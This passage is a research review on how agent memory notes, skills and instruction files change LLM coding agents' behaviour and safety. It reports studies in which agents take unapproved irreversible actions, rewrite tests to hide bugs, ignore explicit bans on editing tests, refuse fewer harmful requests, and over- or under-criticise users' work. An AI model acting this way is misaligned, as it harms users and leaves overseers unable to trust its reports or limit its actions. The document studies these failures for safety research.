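Kariyappa and Suh tested two methods that use the models' ability to spot conflicts when asked. In the first, a second copy of the model checks the incoming messages while the first copy starts on its answer. If the checker finds a conflict, the first copy starts again with a warning. In the second method, the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if it breaks a higher-priority instruction. Reviewing the draft removed between 81% and 99% of failures on format and wording rules, depending on the model. On requests without conflicts, it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check. Neither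 method noticeably worsened the answers to those requests.

Safety reminders can have a less visible cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether such prompts make 13 models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or merely quicker to refuse. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones, then

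d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

Vague safety prompts gave an average d′ of 2.36 and c of 0.506. More explicit prompts that also said what to do by default when in doubt, such as refusing, left d′ almost unchanged at 2.41 but lowered c to 0.363. These averages correspond to refusing 75% of unsafe requests under the vague prompts and 80% under the explicit ones, while refusals of safe requests rose from 4.6% to 5.8%.

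Whether the explicit prompts do more good than harm depends on how common unsafe requests are. With 10,000 safe requests and 100 unsafe ones, they would stop about five more unsafe requests and refuse about 120 more safe ones. In practice they would probably refuse fewer safe requests than that, because many of the safe requests in the study were chosen to look dangerous, and the three strongest models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. But most of the ticket agent's emails are harmless too, so a general order to refuse when in doubt could hold up many messages that the developer has already approved.

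## Lessons that are too broad and what they do to conduct

Suppose the ticket agent's memory contains only one note, "Do not interrupt the developer with questions", which it saved after the developer said "Don't ask me about fonts". The agent may change a payment setting next month without asking, because the note omits that the developer was talking only about fonts. This can happen even if no other rule contradicts the note and no facts have changed, and shortening the list can't prevent it because there is only one rule.

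### How the condition disappears

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of scope. For a session H and the memory m that the agent keeps from it, sc(H) is the set of situations in which the lesson is right, and sc(m) is the set that the memory's wording covers. A memory is too broad if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). An agent can also read a well-worded memory too broadly, for example by taking "no questions about fonts" as a sign that the developer dislikes questions in general.

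In the simplest example, acting without checking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful everywhere else. An agent that exactly follows the note "in c₀, act without checking" does no harm. If the note is only "act without checking", the agent does harm with probability P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later jobs that fall outside the original context. This probability doesn't depend on how many other rules the agent has.

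Repeated editing can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that models sometimes drop these conditions when they merge several experiences. They also group experiences that have little in common and fit lessons too closely to a few repeated cases.

### Permission for one chore, used on another

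Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each agent started with one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

In a new session, the agent then received the note and one of 200 simulated tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life. Each task contained a reason to ask the user before acting that the agent could find if it looked. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9. The system prompt always told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions. For comparison, agents also did the tasks either with no memory or with a raw transcript of the chore instead of the note.

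| Model | Acted unsafely with no memory | With the transcript | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.6 also acted unsafely more often with its notes. In one task, the user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 applied it in none of ten runs without memory, but in all ten runs when it had a note from an earlier task in which it deleted some benchmark results.

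The user had only asked the agent to stop asking questions, but the notes also affected whether it ran checks. In a further 100 tasks with no user available, the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. On the coding tasks in this set, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check and acted in 66% of runs with a note, compared with under 1% without memory.

A note can easily lose a limit by leaving out one word. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of the Claude models' 575 notes tied the preference to that task. The rest dropped "here" or recorded no lasting priority.

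But broad wording can't fully explain the unsafe actions. A judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction, but the notes it rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet its notes were still harmful in most settings. The transcripts, which kept the full context of the chore, also raised the rate of unsafe actions for every Claude model. Better-worded notes would therefore probably solve only part of the problem.

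Notes about a user's feelings changed how agents judged that user's work. When users had asked for kindness after a painful event, Opus 4.7 missed errors in 21.8% of their incorrect maths solutions, up from 15.6%. The opposite lesson had a much larger effect. When users had complained that lenient feedback hurt them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60.5% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. That test used only 40 arguments, but all five Claude models shifted sharply in the same direction.

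### A repair that later hid a bug

Another of Liang and colleagues' experiments begins with a sensible repair. Developers have deliberately changed a small program's output, but a local test still expects the old value. The agent can't edit the program and should update the test. In one note written after ten such repairs, Opus 4.7 said to treat the locked program as the "source of truth" and fix the test to match it.

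The next task looked the same, but the program was wrong and the test was right. According to the documentation in one of the 50 cases, a user with an unknown role should have no permissions, but the code gave that user administrator rights. The correct response was to leave the failing test alone and report the bug. The table shows how often agents instead changed a test so that it no longer caught the bug.

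| Model | No memory | Transcripts of ten repairs | Own note after ten repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.6 rose from 36% without memory to 96% with its notes. In the permissions case, the Claude models hid the bug in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of 15 without. In 30 of those 33, the new test required that an unknown role be able to delete things. This test would fail if a developer later fixed the bug. In one run, Opus 4.7 described the bug as a security problem while reporting that it had changed the test "per our usual pattern".

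A single repair could cause this. After one session, Sonnet 4.6 hid 52.0% of the defects and Sonnet 5 hid 54.2%. More sessions didn't always raise the rate. Opus 4.8 hid 41.2% after ten sessions and 17.8% after fifteen, though each of these two Opus figures is based on only six notes.

The same notes could also lead agents to violate an explicit prohibition. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, the prompt tells the agent not to modify the tests. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with notes. One Sonnet 5 agent dismissed the instruction as "boilerplate" because the task resembled those in its notes, and deleted the contradictory check.

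Liang and colleagues conclude that memory increases cheating more in stronger Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed, going from 18% to 19%. But in these figures, any run that reached the message limit counts as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rose from 22% to 34%, while Opus 4.7 already cheated in 88%, so its rate could not rise much. It is therefore uncertain how a model's strength relates to the effect of its notes.

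These experiments show that an agent's own notes can cause such failures, but not how often this happens in practice. Every later task was designed to fall outside the scope of the original lesson, and the agent had no long history of other notes. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, and having the harness request confirmation before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a saved preference, but they tested neither idea.

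### The 2025 misevolution study

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline a year earlier. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests.

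In another experiment, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated users for 100 rounds. Shao and colleagues gave it the same kind of ten-query safety test every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings, which may explain the change. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but the case fits the pattern of agents turning one successful action into a general policy.

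Shao and colleagues also gave seven models past experiences in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good ratings, even where this harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote the experiences themselves, so this test shows how models use misleading memories but not whether they would write them.

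### What agents learn from harmless work

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues asked which part of harmless experience makes agents less safe (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, April 2026). They had seven models build up memories from ordinary website or household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven carried out more of those requests with the memories than without. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied 50% of the time with memories, up from 37%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 23%, up from 17%.

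Annotators then examined cases in which a memory had made a safe response unsafe. Most of these memories described how to do something. Some gave a general sequence of steps, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. Others recorded an action, such as lighting something, that had been harmless in its original setting but was dangerous in the new one. These two kinds of memory accounted for 83% to 100% of cases in the browser tests, depending on the model, and 61% to 82% in the household tests.

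In the other cases, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had looked safe before because it couldn't produce a plan in the required format. This explained 39% of the household cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so part of the measured loss of safety came from the agent getting better at formatting its plans.

### Separating content, number and examples

Saving a lesson lengthens the agent's context, adds an item to its list of lessons, and turns a record of what happened into an instruction about what to do. Any of these changes could affect the agent's conduct. Comparing an agent before and after learning, as Shao and colleagues did in their test with harmful code, can't show which one did.

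Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by removing the memories and lengthening the system instructions by the same amount. On the browser tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 carried out 48% of harmful requests without memories, 64% with them and 49% with the longer instructions. But the extra text included clarifications and constraints, so it may have made the models slightly more careful.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models "skills", which are reusable written procedures, and tested them on harmful requests from three benchmarks. None of the skills contained harmful instructions. On average, agents took at least one unsafe action on 43.1% of requests without skills and 53.4% with skills chosen to match the request. The rate was 39.1% with unrelated neutral text of the same length and 43.4% with skills chosen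 at random. The increase therefore came from skills that fitted the request, not from extra text or the mere presence of skills.

They also compared skills with the original records of the work that produced them, using Qwen3-30B. The figures are again the share of harmful requests on which the agent did something unsafe.

| What the agent received | Household tasks | Online tools | Computer use |
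|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Original records | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |
| Skills without their step-by-step procedures | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |

In the first two benchmarks, examples in context made little difference, and most of the increase appeared only after a model had turned them into instructions. On computer use, the records alone had about half the effect of the full skills. Rewriting changes a text's length and wording as well as its form, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. Expert-written skills also made agents less safe, so the problem isn't specific to self-written text.

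*The Memory Trap* makes the same comparison with notes that agents wrote for themselves. Sonnet 5 almost never hid a bug after reading ten transcripts of repairs, but usually hid one after reading its own note about them. But when a task involved applying a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts did as much harm as notes for three of the five Claude models. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that, on scientific questions, models were two to four times as likely to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs when they used one of three memory systems as when they had plain chat history.

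The effect of the number of memories is harder to isolate. Zhao and colleagues found that agents behaved less safely when they retrieved seven or nine memories than when they retrieved one or three, but each extra memory also brought new content. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran the same tests on agents with snapshots of a growing memory and on an agent with no memory. Violations rose as the memory grew. Because the tests stayed the same, harder tasks can't explain the rise, but the snapshots still differed in content as well as size. The paper's project page describes a coding agent that collects notes over weeks of routine work, then follows its own note on running a health check and exposes login credentials. The page attributes the leak partly to what the notes had made routine and partly to the growing memory diluting safety cues, so this example doesn't separate the effects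 of content and number either.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the number of rules alone when they supplied random skills, which changed almost nothing. They supplied only three at a time, so the result doesn't rule out that rules may weaken in much longer lists.

### Whether small losses must compound

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that small losses of safety build up from one generation of an agent to the next. For example, an agent that lost 1% of its remaining safe behaviour in each generation would have lost about 40% after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that the rate of loss stays the same and that no safe behaviour is ever restored.

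Changing either assumption changes the outcome a great deal. Let s be the share of safe behaviour that remains. Suppose the agent still loses 1% each time, but someone repairs a twentieth of the accumulated damage:

sₜ₊₁ = 0.99sₜ + 0.05(1 − sₜ)

About 84% then remains after 50 generations, and the share never falls below 83%. If nobody repairs anything but each loss is a tenth smaller than the one before, the share levels off at about 90%.

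The measured declines don't follow the constant-loss curve. In Zhao and colleagues' longest run, Qwen3-32B accumulated harmless experience over more than 800 steps, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from about 52% to 55%. The share it didn't carry out fell from about 48% to 45%, a loss of roughly 0.008% per step. A loss of 1% per step would have left almost none of it. In the household tests, most of the damage came early and then persisted. Shao and colleagues' service agent changed suddenly, and Opus 4.8 hid fewer bugs after fifteen repair sessions than after ten.

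Conduct can still get worse over time. Zhang, Shen and colleagues had a model revise sets of skills over 100 steps, keeping the changes that improved performance on harmless tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action also rose, by 4.9 points. Every final set of skills was less safe than the one it started from.

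The evidence that best fits compounding comes from puzzle-solving, not safety. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 33 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory in at least one of ten attempts. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of turning solutions into lessons, and 38.5% after ten rounds. If every round had cut accuracy by the same proportion as the first, it would have fallen to about 32%.

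On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved every time, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when the model updated its memory after each puzzle. Accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds, when the model processed all the puzzles in a single update, so repetition alone didn't cause the loss.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Shao and colleagues told their agents to use memories only for reference and to decide independently. The Qwen coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its rate of successfully producing harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. This is a useful gain for one added instruction, but the refusal rate was still well below the 99.4% measured before the agent learned anything.

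Saving examples of refusal worked better at limiting harm, but it also made the agent refuse acceptable requests. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless experience and controlled what the agent remembered about them. When GPT-4o's memory included refusals, the rise in harmful conduct largely stopped, even if the memory also held records of harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because it now refused too broadly.

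Another approach leaves the lessons unchanged and checks each action. Zhang, Shen and colleagues added a checker that reviewed every proposed tool call and ended the run if it classified the call as unsafe. For Qwen3-30B with skills, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action fell from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks, from 30.7% to 6.9% with online tools, and from 66.2% to 20.0% on computer use. Success on harmless tasks fell by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but in all three benchmarks it stayed higher than for an agent with neither skills nor a checker.

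## Whether accumulated instructions help coding agents

Saved skills made agents better at harmless tasks and less safe with harmful ones, so whether instructions help depends on what a study measures. Researchers have measured the overall effect most often in coding, where three outcomes are easy to confuse: whether the agent solves the task, how many resources it uses, and whether it follows the instructions. For example, following the ticket agent's rule to run only one folder's tests saves forty minutes but doesn't make the code more correct, and an agent that ignores the rule may still solve the task.

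### Success and cost with and without a file

In the latest version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues at ETH Zurich test four coding agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first set has 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in popular projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so the model that would do the work first explored the code and wrote one. The second set, CTXBENCH, has 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own files. An agent solves a task if its code passes tests the agent can't see.

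| Model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, model's file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model's file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average across the four models, a model-written file lowered success by about half a point on SWE-bench and two points on CTXBENCH, while a developer-written file raised it by about two points. Neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect. Each CTXBENCH score has a standard error of about four points, so the study is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

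The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files raised it by over 20% on average. Developers' files raised it by up to 19% and added an average of 3.34 steps per task. Agents given a file ran more tests and searched and read more of the code, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens.

Agents also tended to use the tools the files named. They ran the package manager uv 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Part of that difference must come from the projects, since a file is unlikely to mention uv if the project doesn't use it. But agents also used the named tools more with a file than without one on the same tasks.

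Disobedience therefore doesn't explain why the files failed to help. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that model-written files mostly repeat the project's other documents. To test this, they deleted those documents after the models had written the files. The model-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files, though they left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost. Most of the instruction files contained an overview of the code, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

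The content of an instruction file seems to matter more than its length. Removing instructions about testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost per CTXBENCH task from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. File length had no clear effect on cost or success, and McMillan similarly found that it had no effect on compliance.

The 2026 workshop version of Gloaguen and colleagues' paper advised people to write only minimal requirements, because unnecessary ones make tasks harder. The latest version recommends specific instructions that add to what the code and its documentation contain.

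### A warning about slow tests

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) worked on tasks from three Python projects. The agents had either no instructions, the developers' whole `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, or topic files they could open when needed. Each agent tried each task three times under each condition, producing 288 scored runs.

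One of the projects, a compiler called opshin, had a file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. The last two columns cover Claude Code's work on that project.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed, Claude Code | Tasks passed, Codex | Full test runs per attempt, opshin | Time per attempt, opshin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% | 3.67 | 45 minutes |
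| The whole file | 55.6% | 56.9% | 2.44 | 34 minutes |
| Topic files | 55.6% | 52.9% | 1.67 | 34 minutes |

The instructions made no measurable difference to success, but the experiment could have detected only a very large one. It had 17 tasks, and on most of them an agent either always passed or always failed. Khatri estimated by simulation that the experiment would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take at least 120 tasks.

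The opshin result resembles the ticket agent's situation. Claude Code seems to have followed the warning and saved about ten minutes per attempt, which pass rates don't measure. But Khatri noticed this only afterwards, and the evidence comes from at most five tasks. Codex's times didn't change, and on another project, where the tests were fast, Claude Code took slightly longer with the file than without it.

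### Why another study found shorter runs

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a saving with Codex and the model gpt-5.2-codex. Codex attempted 124 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 10 projects, each with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. No pull request changed more than 100 lines or five files.

With the file, the median time fell by 29%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, and median output tokens fell by 17%. But median input tokens rose by 3.4%, and agents read far more text than they write. Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code was correct, though they inspected 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt.

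Only the first two of the three studies measured success, and neither found an effect. The studies' results on token use differ, even for similar agents. In the ETH Zurich study, developers' files led GPT-5.2 to use 20% more reasoning tokens, whereas Codex wrote less with a file in Lulla and colleagues' study.

Lulla and colleagues speculate that a description of the project reduces how much the agent has to explore. That fits poorly with the ETH Zurich finding that overviews didn't lead agents to the right files sooner. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies used tasks that were informative for different agents, but describes the ETH Zurich study as testing only Claude, when it also tested Codex and Qwen Code.

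A likelier explanation is that whether instructions save time depends on what they require and how often the tasks call for it. Suppose one rule saves the ticket agent 37 minutes of testing but matters in only one session out of twenty, while another adds two minutes of checks to every session. The first rule saves an average of 1.85 minutes per session, so the agent is slightly slower with both rules than with neither. A study whose tasks all needed the slow tests would find that the same rules save a lot of time. This could explain why the results differ, but no one has tested it by giving both sets of tasks to the same agent.

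### What a success score misses

A test suite checks what a program does, and often several designs would pass. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) examined cases where all the existing code in a project made one design choice but the developers now wanted another. The agents' code passed the hidden tests in 238 of 240 runs, so the pass rate would not have shown the benefit of a written rule. Agents made the choice the developers wanted in none of 60 runs without guidance, 38 of 60 with code examples alone, and 59 of 60 with a written rule.

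That experiment involved one clear rule that applied directly to the task. Agents comply much less often with the many policies that a mature project may have for code style, documentation and commit structure. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) turned such policies into automatic checks and found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from July 2026, violated 44.7% of them. One agent's change passed every test but broke the project's contribution guidelines.

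The benefits of prohibitions are especially easy to miss in benchmark scores. The theatre's tests presumably use a simulated payment service, so code that charges a real card in live use could pass all of them. A rule against this could prevent serious harm without raising the score.

Following rules can also lower an agent's score. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0% to 67.7% after it followed a rule that conflicted with the task.

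### Compliance in real commits

Benchmarks can't measure how often agents follow the instructions that real projects use. In November 2026, Voria et al. compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made under them in 268 public projects. People wrote some of the instructions and agents may have written others, but the results don't separate the two.

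A language model first extracted candidate instructions. The researchers kept those that were explicit, called for a concrete action, and could be checked from the changed files. For each one, another model wrote ten checking programs and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a program if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another program gave largely the same results. They then ran the accepted programs on commits that touched the relevant kind of file.

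| Stage | Instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Explicit and calling for a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also checkable from the changed files | 6,552 |
| With an accepted checking program | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

Of the 2,053 instructions, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but hardly any individual instruction had a rate close to that.

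Small samples account for part of this split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter of instructions had one, which meant that compliance with them could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never. If agents instead had an independent 60% chance of following an instruction in each relevant commit, they would follow only about 9% of instructions with five such commits either always or never (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵).

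Faulty checks could also explain some of the 37.3% of instructions that agents supposedly never followed. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted programs and found that only 67 correctly tested their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a rule about naming files used `seat_map.py` as an example, a faulty program might require that exact name and fail every commit. The programs also examined whole files, so a violation that predated the agent's work could count against it each time it edited that file.

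Other errors made compliance look higher than it was. About 62% of the accepted programs counted a commit as compliant when it contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered commits by file type to reduce this problem, but a commit can touch the right type of file without giving the agent any occasion to follow the rule. It isn't clear whether the errors, taken together, overstate or understate compliance.

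Agents followed instructions about implementation details, such as naming and code structure, 63.6% of the time on average. They followed instructions about testing 49.2% of the time and instructions about the development process, including conventions for commits and branches, 34.0% of the time. Only the gap between implementation and testing remained significant when the researchers limited the comparison to instructions with more commits.

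Compliance also varied by agent, averaging 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up in the stricter comparison, but its lead over Codex didn't. The agents worked in different projects under different instructions, so Copilot may have had easier rules.

Much of what people want from an agent can't be checked from a commit. Even when an instruction is clear, such as running a code checker before finishing, the finished files usually don't show whether the agent followed it. Of the 99 security instructions that seemed checkable, only 18 reached the final analysis. Such a study couldn't cover the ticket agent's bans on charging cards and sending unapproved email, because they concern actions rather than files.

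There was also no comparison with the same agents working without the instructions, so the figures measure how often the agents' work matched the instructions but not how much the instructions changed it. An agent may name its variables in the required style because the surrounding code uses that style, or because most programmers do.

### Notes gathered from experience

Most of these files resemble the developer's rules in the ticket agent's list more than the agent's own notes. The models in the ETH Zurich study wrote their own files in one sense, but each did so by reading the project before it had made any mistakes there. Much of that content was redundant because a later session could read the same documents. The ticket agent learned from the developer's complaint that long test runs blocked a machine other people needed, which it could not have learned from the code.

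Lessons from experience could therefore be more useful than a generated overview, but Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich didn't test this. They leave learning from earlier tasks to future work and mention ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet as possible approaches. ACE's gains on AppWorld came from lessons about operating simulated apps, so they may not carry over to fixing bugs in a large, documented project.

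Khatri's near misses suggest where such lessons could help. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried only after a request had failed. Khatri classes this as a lack of skill, which no general project file would have fixed. Yet an agent that got feedback on the failure could save the rule "Renew login tokens before they expire", which might help on a similar task.

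Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested something closer to this. Their benchmark has 99 bug-fixing tasks and records from 300 earlier tasks that agents had solved. A separate model condensed each record into a note of about 270 tokens describing where the fault was, what caused it, and how the agent fixed and checked it. A new agent received the note that seemed most relevant. If the new agent's fix failed a check, it also saw the detailed record of the earlier edits once.

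Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 27.6% of tasks with this memory and 24.9% without it, over three attempts at each task. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although the success rate was higher with the memory in all three rounds. Cost fell by 17%, and average time fell from 11.9 minutes to 8.8.

The form of the notes mattered. Ordinary summaries and full records didn't raise success, even when the researchers supplied the right earlier task, and full records raised the cost per task by 70%. In tests of five models, the memory helped the mid-range ones but lowered success by several percentage points for the strongest. A capable agent may already be on the right track, and a note about someone else's solution may distract it.

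These notes describe particular repairs and are not binding rules. They also came from the benchmark's solved tasks, so the agent wasn't learning from its own failures. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes a project's history from an agent's own record of trial and error, and warns that keeping more experience isn't necessarily better.

Tests with prepared histories may also overstate the benefit, as Xu and colleagues found with handwritten histories. Most of the advantage came from the example of checking the result, and without it success fell from 88% to 58%. An agent that builds its own list may never record such a check, because its first attempt succeeded without needing one.

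## Pruning, retrieval and enforcement

A list of lessons from experience needs upkeep, whether or not it raises the agent's success rate. A maintainer can delete rules that aren't useful enough to keep, merge overlapping ones, load each rule only when it applies, or turn rules into code that checks the agent's work. Researchers have tested all four methods, but on different tasks, so nobody can rank them yet.

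### Keeping only the rules that pay for themselves

Designers of learning programs met a similar problem in the 1980s. PRODIGY, a planning program, searched through possible steps to solve problems such as stacking blocks or scheduling jobs in a workshop. It learned rules about which steps to prefer or avoid, but it had to check at each decision whether those rules applied, so even correct rules could slow it down. Researchers called this the utility problem.

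Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, required the total benefit of applying a rule to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. As an average per session, a rule's utility is

u = f × s − c

where f is how often the rule applies, s is the average saving when it does, and c is the cost of considering it in every session. If u is negative, the rule should go. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Minton's book of the same title, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast. ExpeL and ACE also keep a tally for each rule, but they count a model's votes and labels instead of measured savings.

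A language model uses a few tokens to consider a rule and may follow other rules less closely as a result. The invented figures below represent both effects together as three seconds per session.

| Rule | How often it matters | Saving each time | Average saving per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the changed folder's tests | 1 session in 20 | 37 minutes | 111 seconds | +108 |
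| The same rule, after the theatre buys a faster machine | 1 in 20 | 110 seconds | 5.5 seconds | +2.5 |
| Check the balcony file first | 1 in 200 | 5 minutes | 1.5 seconds | −1.5 |
| Never charge a real card, counting only time saved | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Never charge a real card, counting 20 hours of refunds and apologies | 1 in 10,000 | 20 hours | 7.2 seconds | +4.2 |

Under the formula, a developer who counts only time saved on ordinary work would delete the ban on charging real cards. Counting the harm it prevents would justify keeping it, but a trial would rarely reveal that harm. In 500 sessions without the ban, there would be only about a 5% chance of even one real charge, and the trial would have caused that charge. The developer has to estimate the harm or exempt core directives from pruning.

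The formula also keeps the test rule after the new machine arrives, because the rule still saves nearly two minutes when it applies and the calculation leaves out any bugs the other folders' tests would have caught. Zito-Wolf adds that useless rules can dilute the savings credited to good ones, so a program may misjudge both.

*SAGEAgent* (Qu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning on rules that an agent wrote for itself. The agent decides how many tests a patient with a brain tumour needs before predicting survival. The tests come in a fixed order, from basic personal details through scans and tissue analysis to genetic profiling. After every ten patients, a language model reviews the results and proposes rules, such as stopping after the scan if the expected error is small. A rule's effectiveness is the share of cases where the agent followed it that rank in the top quarter by reward,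 so a useless rule should score about 25%.

The researchers ran this process five times on different groups of patients. On average, the agent proposed 10.8 rules per run, and 4.6 survived. The two main rules for stopping early appeared within the first two reviews, and the program never removed them. But it discarded 13 versions of a rule for ordering tissue analysis after the scan across the runs. Adding learned rules to the agent's prediction tools cut the average burden of testing from 84% of a full work-up to 71%. Adding a memory of similar cases as well cut it to 45%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the full work-up.

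These scores may overstate how well the stopping rules work. The reward subtracts the cost of each test, so stopping early raises it directly. The score also compares different patients, whereas a stricter evaluation would compare the same case with and without the rule. *RIMRULE* (2026) makes that comparison in one of its filters, which keeps a new rule only if it improves the result on the request that led to it. An overly broad rule can still pass this filter because it was right for that request.

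### Merging rules in batches

Consolidation is a separate pass that merges, rewrites or removes saved rules. The Auto-Dreamer system of Ye and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. After each session, a model adds new entries to the memory without reading the old ones.
2. Every eight or ten sessions, a second model receives the new entries and any older ones that the agent has retrieved in that time.
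3. The second model can search the memory and reread the original sessions. It then writes a replacement for the entries it received.
4. The program removes the originals and leaves the rest of the memory alone.

Ye and colleagues trained the second model by reinforcement learning. The model earned more reward if an agent did well with the replacement entries, and if removing some of them at random made the agent do worse. The second condition discourages duplicates, since an agent can lose one copy of a lesson without doing worse.

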